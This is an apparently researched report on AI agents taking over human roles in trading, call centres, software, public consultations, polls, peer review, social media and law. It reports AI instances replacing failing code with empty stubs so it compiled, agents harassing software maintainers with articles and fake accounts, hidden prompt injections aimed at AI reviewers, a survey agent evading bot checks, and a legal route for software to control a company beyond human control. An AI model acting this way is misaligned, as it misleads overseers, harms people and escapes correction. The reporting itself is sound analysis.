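The best official estimates of automated trading are old and vary with the definition used. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), estimated that high-frequency firms, which trade very fast with their own money, accounted for half or more of US share trading. The European regulator ESMA (2014) found that they made 24% of share trades by value when counting only specialist firms, but 43% when counting every firm that often changed or cancelled orders within a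 tenth of a second. These figures leave out the slower algorithms that brokers use for pension funds. Industry estimates that include them commonly range from 60% to 80% of US share trading.

Floor traders lost most of their work long before the floors closed. CME Group in Chicago closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when they handled 1% of its futures trading. Nanette Byrnes reported in *MIT Technology Review* (2017) that Goldman Sachs had 600 share traders at its New York headquarters in 2000 and two in 2017, when 200 engineers supported its trading programs.

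When the New York Stock Exchange became a shareholder company in 2006, members who owned a seat received cash and shares, while clerks on the trading floor, who owned no seats, got nothing from the conversion. People still own the shares that programs trade, directly or through pension funds, but few firms profit from speed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found that six firms won more than 80% of the races to trade first on the London Stock Exchange.

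### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September:

1. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
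2. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts. At 2:41 their programs began selling them again to limit their holdings, largely to one another, so volume rose although few lasting buyers had arrived.
3. The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell 3% in about four minutes.
4. Many firms' programs stopped trading because prices were moving so strangely. Offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
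5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover.
6. Buyers had meanwhile disappeared from the market for many individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of that size, which its traders had handled partly by hand, took more than five hours. Researchers still dispute how much this order contributed to the crash. A British trader later admitted to placing large fake orders in the same market. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), concluded that high-frequency firms did not start the crash but made it worse.

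A rule that people had written beforehand stopped the fall, since nobody could have stopped it by hand in those 15 seconds. Regulators then added others. The SEC made brokers check orders against risk limits before sending them to an exchange, and US exchanges now pause trading in a share whose price moves too far within minutes. Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

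Regulators have had less success inspecting the programs. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a rule that would let it inspect trading firms' source code without a subpoena. The firms objected, and the commission dropped the whole proposal in 2020. People have therefore found it easier to halt automated markets than to examine how their software works. A five-minute pause in a share market harms hardly anyone, but a hospital or a tax office could not stop so easily.

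### Bots on the web and agents that buy

Estimates of how much web traffic comes from software vary widely. The security company Imperva put it at 51% in 2024, the first time in a decade that it had exceeded human traffic. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, usually attributes about 30% of all requests to bots. In its review of 2025, it also counted requests for web pages alone, and software made 53% of those in early December.

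Much of the difference comes from what the companies count. If a person opens a page with 60 images and other files, and a bot fetches only the page's text, the person's browser makes 61 requests and the bot makes one. Bots then account for half of the page requests but less than 2% of all requests. The companies also have different customers, and many of Imperva's hired it because bots were attacking them.

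Counting bots also involves guesswork. Some bots give their name with each request, and operators can check the name against a list of known internet addresses. For other visitors, operators use the address, browser details and click pattern to estimate the probability that the visitor is a bot. An AI agent that works through its owner's browser can look just like its owner, so counts may miss the agents that matter most for shopping.

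Most bots are not AI agents. Many copy pages for search engines, check prices or try stolen passwords. In Cloudflare's review, AI bots of all kinds made about 4% of page requests, roughly as many as Google's main search crawler. Bots that fetch pages in response to a user's question to an AI system made a small share of those requests, though their traffic grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. This growth is a poor measure of displacement, because an agent that compares fifty shops makes fifty visits for one purchase.

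There is no reliable total for what AI agents buy. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI and agents "influenced" a fifth of online orders in the 2025 holiday season, but that figure includes purchases people made themselves after seeing a shop's own product recommendations. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (2025), used sales records from 973 online shops and found that about 0.2% of visits came from links in ChatGPT. Those visitors, too, usually made any purchases themselves. A shop may not know when an agent pays, because it receives an ordinary card payment. Payment companies have begun to label such purchases, which should eventually allow a proper count.

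### Call centres

Customer service is one of the jobs in which companies have used AI most openly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

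In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely cause. The cause may be AI, but it may also be another change specific to call centres, such as better self-service apps or cuts after heavy hiring in the pandemic. Revelio Labs estimates the headcounts largely from online career profiles, which are less reliable than payroll records.

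Some workers clearly lose from the change. Of those who move to other jobs, only 10.8% go into technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money.

The Philippine industry association nevertheless says that its contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, *The Straits Times* reported in November 2026. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* puts the workforce at 2 million, nearly double its size in 2016, so the increase was roughly 3%. The association has an interest in reporting growth. Its members also do accounts and other back-office work, so part of the growth may be outside call centres.

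Both sets of figures can be right if the remaining work is moving to countries with lower wages, and AI may help it move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. A Filipino worker could therefore benefit from the same software that displaces an American worker, until agents can handle the whole call.

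### Labour's share of income

US workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Their share for the full year is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929. A narrower official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

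The models of copyable workers predict a falling labour share, but the share began to fall long before copyable AI agents existed. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that it had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades, began to decline in 2001 and had fallen particularly steeply over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Barr named three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent gains in productivity mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment.

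Tariffs also lower labour's measured share of income. Suppose a business sector produces $100 of income, of which workers get $60 and owners $40. If tariffs add $5 to prices and the government collects it, the official figures show $105 of income and a labour share of 57%, although workers and owners still divide the $100 as before. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removed such taxes and found no decline between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. He regards a falling labour share as the surest sign that companies are adopting AI agents, so he took this as evidence that they had not yet done so on a large scale.

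His data end before the latest declines. The official labour share was 1.8% lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 1.6% lower in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Tariffs were already high in the autumn of 2025, so they probably explain less of the most recent decline. Prices rose faster than pay in 2026, partly because of oil, which also lowers the share. AI could be contributing without replacing anyone, since companies that sell chips and computing make large profits with few employees. The falling labour share shows that owners are gaining on workers, but these causes can't be separated using the share alone.

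### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers looking for early effects of AI on employment have focused on beginners, whose tasks tend to be simple and well defined. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The researchers compared workers within the same firm and month, so the decline could not be due to some firms doing badly.

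Other causes could still have affected beginners in these occupations most. In 2022, interest rates rose sharply and a US tax change made software development more expensive. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. And when the decline began, few companies were making much use of AI.

Studies using different data agree more on the pattern than on its size. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in January 2026 that young people were getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, while layoffs had hardly changed. In March, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and a barely statistically significant drop of about 14% in the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of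 AI chatbot use to official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Danish companies may have adopted AI differently, and the study covers a period before agents were common.

According to *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* (이, 2026), Goldman Sachs reported in August 2026 that job growth since late 2022 had been slower in the industries most exposed to automation by AI. The slowdown was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States, and in call centres and entry-level jobs. US tax law cannot explain the slowdown in Germany, but higher interest rates could.

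A company that uses agents instead of hiring beginners displaces people without dismissing anyone. The people it would have hired do not strike or receive severance pay, and many never learn that an agent does the work. Ten years later, the company may also have too few experienced staff to supervise its agents.

### One engineer in place of a team

Two software projects from 2026 show the change in more detail than employment statistics can. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved its 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with up to 64 instances of Claude running at once.

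The instances worked in small groups in which one translated a file, two looked only for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. They worked through the night, and saved 306 changes between two and three in the morning on 6 May. Early on, some ran commands that hid or discarded changes that others had not yet saved. When Sumner asked them to make the program compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He responded to both problems by correcting the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

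The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At an assumed $250,000 per engineer, their work would have cost $750,000. The instances used existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks, to see whether the new version behaved like the old one. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and no human team did the same job for comparison.

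GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, made a similar change to the program that runs its Copilot agents. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) gives the company's account. The new version has more than 800,000 lines. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, it took about three and a half months and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, and cost $120,000 in tokens. The same article reports Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software.

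Rewriting existing software suits agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, as Engineer's Codex explains. Many copies of an agent can also work on a thousand files at once. Agents' speed helps too, because when people rewrite a program by hand, others keep adding features to the old version, and a nine-month plan can take two years, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. When designing a new product, agents have no existing program to copy, and far more of the work is deciding what people want.

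Agents took over most of the programming in both projects, but a human engineer remained in charge of each. Sumner decided that the change was worth making, spent three hours settling the rules of translation, watched for errors and chose when to accept the result. He read much of the code but not all of it because he couldn't, so he relied on tests and on reviews by other instances of the same model to approve it. An engineer who approves work this way is still in charge but has less direct knowledge of what he is approving.

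### What reaches the statistics, and when

Neither rewrite would appear in employment data. Sumner says that without agents he would have left Bun in its old language and kept fixing faults one by one, so no team lost the work to them. Toub's colleagues continued to add features. Records of company spending and of who writes the code can show within weeks that agents have taken over tasks, but headcounts change only when employers stop hiring or let people go. A workplace can take even longer to close. Chicago's futures pits stayed open until 99% of the trade had left them.

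Role displacement is even harder to detect, because statistical offices record people's job titles, not who makes the decisions. A manager who approves everything her agent proposes still counts as a manager. No country collects figures on this, but companies could measure it from their own logs by counting how often people reject an agent's proposal and how often the rejection changes the outcome.

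Loss of influence is even harder to detect in these data. Labour's share of income is an unreliable measure of it, because that share can fall while voters remain able to tax the profits, and could hold steady while agents made the important decisions. The CFTC's failed attempt to see trading firms' source code is more direct evidence, but the firms' owners and the commission's own members, rather than the software, defeated it.

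## Reports of AI agents in politics, public administration and online communities

Reports from politics and online communities give some evidence of whether people still affect public decisions, which employment data can't show. Agents can write to an official, answer a poll or join a debate without anyone hiring them. Whether copying them adds influence depends mainly on whether an institution counts submissions or people.

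Suppose a city proposes a rule and 5,000 residents send comments. One operator then has agents write another 50,000, each worded differently. The residents' comments now make up about 9% of the total. If the city instead accepts only one response from each verified person, the operator can submit just one of 5,001 responses, however many agents it runs.

Officials can also ignore the totals and judge each argument on its merits, as US federal agencies are supposed to do, but the copies then take up their time. At two minutes each, 5,000 comments take about 167 hours to read and 55,000 take about 1,833, roughly a year's work for one person. Software can sort the comments instead. According to TechRound, the British government's AI tool Consult analysed the responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic treatments. But if such a tool reports how many comments raise each theme, the operator's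 themes will still have the highest counts.

### Comments on proposed rules

People can swamp a public consultation without AI. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake. One college student sent 7.7 million of them under invented names. Campaigns like this usually reuse a few texts, so software can group the duplicates.

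*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid scheme, which a program submitted to the federal website. They made up 55% of the comments received. People who later tried to tell them from human comments were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

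Mass public comments may have affected a decision in Southern California in June 2025, when the regional air quality agency voted on fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" advocacy campaigns. The agency normally receives a handful of comments on an item. Its cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the senders to check that they had sent the comments. Of the five who replied, two had sent them and three knew nothing about them. The board then rejected the fees 7 to 5, against the advice of its own staff, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

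Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were fake. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so many senders may have knowingly approved a letter that software drafted for them. Nobody outside the company knows how it used AI. The board also had other reasons to vote no, since almost 40 local governments opposed the fees and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The fees would have passed only if at least two of the seven opponents had switched sides. Agency insiders nevertheless told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, 2026).

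The agency checked senders only after their comments had arrived, and most of the people it contacted did not reply. Asking each sender to confirm by email before accepting a comment would have caught messages sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them. This check would not stop an operator who controls thousands of email accounts.

### Online surveys

Pollsters question a limited number of people, and many polls use online panels that anyone can join to earn small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes such surveys. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income, state and political party, and it kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent. It could also imitate human reading speed, mouse movements and typing errors.

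Westwood tested the agent on 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents, and had it answer each one as 300 different invented people. It failed 10 times in 6,000. Some surveys try to expose AI with tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined nearly 98% of these. Completing a survey cost about five cents, while a typical one pays $1.50, so people have a financial motive to run such agents even if they don't care about politics.

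An operator who wanted to influence the results could have changed the apparent leader in any of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign by adding 10 to 52 fake respondents. The numbers are small because the race was close. If a poll finds 760 people for one candidate and 744 for the other, adding 17 fake respondents for the second candidate reverses the order. A careful reader would already have called that poll a tie because the lead was within the margin of error. Westwood calculated that pushing the results outside that margin would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents.

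Researchers disagree about how many agents already take surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11–16% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but no more than 1% on any other platform. Most of the flagged responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned bots rather than AI agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed tests for AI, depending on the platform. The same tests wrongly flagged only 2.4% of people who took them in person.

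Neither result is conclusive. The survey company Prolific funded the first study and supplied its main detection tool. The tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people, but Westwood said in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders cannot check the tool because Prolific has not released it. The higher figures may include people who asked a chatbot for help as well as agents posing as people. Another survey company, CloudResearch, has detected fully autonomous agents on its panels, but Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, puts them at less than 0.1% of traffic.

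Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a well-run panel, where the company tracks each member's devices and behaviour over months. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound, and Westwood did not test an agent on such a panel. For important polls, Westwood recommends choosing respondents by postal address, because an operator could add fake respondents only by controlling the homes that the pollster picks.

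### Peer review and courts

Scientific conferences and journals ask a few experts to review each paper before deciding whether to accept it. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or heavily altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. They compared word frequencies in these reviews with those in reviews known to come from people or from a language model. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, as entirely AI-written.

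Conference organisers choose the reviewers and know who they are, so an operator can't add 50,000 reviews with copies of an agent. Agents are involved because real reviewers give them the work. Verifying reviewers' identities therefore stops copies from outnumbering people, but it doesn't ensure that people do the thinking. Some authors have exploited this by hiding instructions to AI reviewers to be positive, using white text that a person would not see in the paper.

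In 2026, the organisers of ICML, another AI conference, also hid instructions that made a language model include certain phrases in its review. They then rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had promised to review others' work without AI but submitted reviews containing the phrases. This method catches reviewers who copy an AI's text without reading it closely, but not those who rewrite the text or ask the AI only for a verdict.

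AI has mostly caused trouble in courts through invented citations. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about such inventions, which had more than 500 entries from around the world by the end of 2025. Judges and opposing lawyers lose time checking citations, but a judge still decides the case, and filing ten briefs gives an argument no more weight than filing one. Fees also discourage mass filing. Filing a civil case in US federal court costs $405, so 50,000 cases would cost about $20 million.

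### Coordinated AI personas

Much political argument takes place on social media, which usually measures support by counting posts, likes and views. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas on these platforms. Each persona would keep a stable identity and memory, vary its wording, and adapt to the replies it received, with little human direction. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to believe, so a few thousand personas in different communities could make a fringe view look like common sense. Schroeder and colleagues also expect operators to flood the web with text so that future AI models learn from it.

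Experiments support parts of this mechanism. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false "up" vote as soon as they appeared. Their final ratings were 25% higher on average. Personas that can reply may also persuade people more than posts do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o changed British adults' opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

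AI can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models talk to people in Britain for about seven minutes about a real petition. In the second of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with people who talked about a neutral topic. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models mostly mobilised supporters rather than changing minds. The researchers paid participants, whereas a persona on social media has to win people's attention first.

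In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. Another group had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

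The effect was small partly because 40% of the first group never encountered an argument about basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their views moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's owner would struggle to change users' politics unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about personas that work together, because each user heard from only one assistant and never from an apparent majority.

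Evidence from real campaigns is also mixed. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of the accounts' content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A later Russian campaign had more success in shifting what people discussed. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed researchers who followed 11 invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president. In the week after each story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of all posts about him on X. That campaign relied mainly on human influencers to spread the stories. But other Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fake videos before the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*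 (2026).

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum from November 2024 to March 2025, in the closest thing yet to a field test of hidden personas. Their draft paper reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human users did. But people post on this forum because they want others to challenge their views, which makes them unusually easy to persuade. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts that the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and that Reddit banned the accounts. No one has yet documented a full swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, calls the capabilities of such swarms "emerging rather than entrenched".

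Schroeder and colleagues also warn that personas could harass people until they withdraw from public life. A single agent can already pressure a volunteer. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting program, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published an article accusing him of prejudice. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, during a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

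### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, where people were only supposed to watch. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, and newspapers around the world covered them. Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database, and that about 17,000 people owned the agents' accounts, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* adds that one person could register millions of agents with a simple program, and that people could pose as agents when posting.

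The number of registered accounts on Moltbook kept rising, and the homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) advertised more than 2.8 million. Far fewer agents posted or commented. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers most of the site's posts and comments and reports that 175,036 different agents wrote them, about 6% of the advertised number.

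*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents on Moltbook acted without a person prompting them. OpenClaw agents there normally ran on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, so an agent that posts every four hours, give or take one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign that a person was intervening. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

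Li checked this method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which fits close human involvement. But a simple script with no AI can post every four hours, and an agent that reacts to events will post irregularly even if no person is involved. Regular timing also doesn't show who chose the content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

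The most famous posts on Moltbook are the weakest evidence of independent agents. Li traced six phenomena that had spread widely on the site and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. Nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, so few exchanges became conversations. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of how easily about 17,000 people can look like 1.5 million participants than of a society run by agents.

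### AI ministers, candidates and benefit decisions

Some governments have openly given AI systems public roles. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement and make it "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, told parliament that it was "not here to replace people" (Fortune, 2025).

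Legally, Diella is not a minister. The broadcaster DW reports that the president's decree did not list it among the 16 members of the cabinet and made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. It is less clear how much Diella decides in practice. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which campaigns for transparent procurement, told DESIblitz that there had been "very little transparency" about what the AI presents. If officials always follow its recommendations, Diella has displaced them from the decision, even though Rama answers for the result. The people who build such a system also gain power over contracts. In December 2025 Albanian anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

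The law firm McCarthy Tétrault reports that Albania also plans to give 83 members of parliament AI assistants by the end of 2026. The assistants would summarise debates members missed and suggest how to respond, but the members would keep their votes.

Voters have shown little interest in AI candidates. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the British Parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve" and promised to vote as people instructed him through a chatbot. He received 179 votes. In the same year Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said he would let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He received 327 votes, about 3%. Both men were legally the candidates, and either could have ignored his chatbot after winning.

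Automated benefit decisions have affected far more people, and the worst cases involved ordinary software. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It often issued fraud findings and demands for repayment with heavy penalties before any official had looked at the file. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with an average of their yearly income, which produced false debts for people whose work was irregular. The government pursued more than 400,000 people before accepting that the method was unlawful.

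Newer systems tend to leave the final step to a person. In 2024 Nevada hired Google to build an AI system that reads unemployment appeal records and drafts a ruling for a human referee to check. Whether the referee still decides in practice will depend on how much time the state allows for each check.

| Case | Who held the legal power | Who decided in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | The prime minister | Unclear, because the government has published little |
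| AI Steve and VIC | Endacott and Miller, if they had won | Nobody, because both lost |
| MiDAS, Michigan | The state's unemployment agency | Software, in the fully automated cases |
| Robodebt, Australia | Ministers and their department | Officials chose the formula, and software applied it |
| Nevada's appeals system | Human referees | Referees, starting from an AI draft |

### Roles that have passed to agents, and roles that have become harder

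Software took over the role of Michigan's fraud investigators in thousands of cases by making the finding itself. This happened a decade ago with a program far simpler than an AI agent, so whether software replaces people in government depends less on its capability than on whether officials let its output take effect unchecked. The state kept the power to reverse this and did so, but too late for many claimants.

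Peer review is the clearest recent case. If a reviewer submits an AI's verdict under their own name without reading the paper, the agent has taken over the reviewer's judgement. The conference organisers still accept or reject the paper, but they rely on a verdict that no expert reached. The detection figures suggest that this happens in a substantial minority of reviews at AI conferences, whose reviewers probably use AI more than most. The figures can't show how many reviewers formed their own opinion first and used AI only to write it up.

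In consultations, polls and courts, people still make the decisions, but they have to spend more time working out what is genuine. This can reduce people's influence even if no agent takes over a role. An air quality board that stops trusting emails will rely more on organisations it already knows and on people who can join a weekday meeting. About 250 people joined the board's meeting on a Friday in June, in a region of millions.

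## What the law lets an AI agent own, sign and answer for

When an AI agent orders bread or misleads a customer, courts look for the person or company behind it. AI agents don't have legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in their own names.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf, such as a buyer for a shop. An AI agent does not count as one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that judges often follow, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can still make a binding contract for their users, even if no person looked at the terms.

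Principals cannot escape liability by blaming the software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812.

Courts have more trouble with a bad bargain that no person chose. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges asked what the program's author had known when he wrote it, and they let the trades stand. That question suits a program with fixed rules, but nobody writes out an AI agent's choices in advance, so judges may have to ask what the owner allowed the agent to do and whether she should have checked on it.

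### Bank accounts, leases and staff

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that banks ask new customers for documents that only people and registered companies can have. The OpenLife agents, for example, could not open accounts by themselves. A landlord wants a tenant who can be sued for unpaid rent. A US employer needs a tax number, and the tax authority issues one only if the application names a responsible individual. Andon Labs therefore signed the lease for its San Francisco shop and employs the staff, although an agent chose them.

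These rules determine who holds title and who owes money, but an owner can still let her agent make the decisions by signing whatever it proposes.

### Control without personhood

Cryptocurrency lets an agent control money without a bank. Anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys can receive payments, and whoever holds the private key can spend the money. According to Hu and Fangting, some hardware lets an agent create a key that even the person who started the agent cannot extract. A court could rule that the money belongs to that person or to a creditor, but nobody could move it without the key.

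Xu proposes that agents also replace courts with smart contracts, which are programs that hold a payment and release it when a condition is met. One agent could hire another to do a calculation, and the program would pay once it had checked a mathematical proof of the result. This works only where a program can check the work, which it could not do for a builder's roof repair. Smart contracts are also hard to stop when they go wrong. In 2016, after a thief exploited a fault in an investment fund called The DAO, users of the Ethereum network had to split the network to undo the theft.

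Companies offer another route, because a company is already a legal person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described in 2014 and 2015 how software might control one that nobody owns:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company and is its only member, or owner.
2. The company's founding agreement commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the company continues with no members.

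The company could then own property and make contracts, while the program made its decisions. Some US states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argues that a founding agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), replied that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes as letting software escape human control. Another critic, the law professor Lynn LoPucki, took the possibility more seriously. According to *How to Count AIs*, LoPucki supports a ban, arguing that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime.

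Courts have not settled the dispute, and such a company would still struggle to open a bank account. But an owner can give an agent most of the same control without Bayern's method by letting it run an ordinary company, as the grocery's owner did.

### Who acted, and who should pay?

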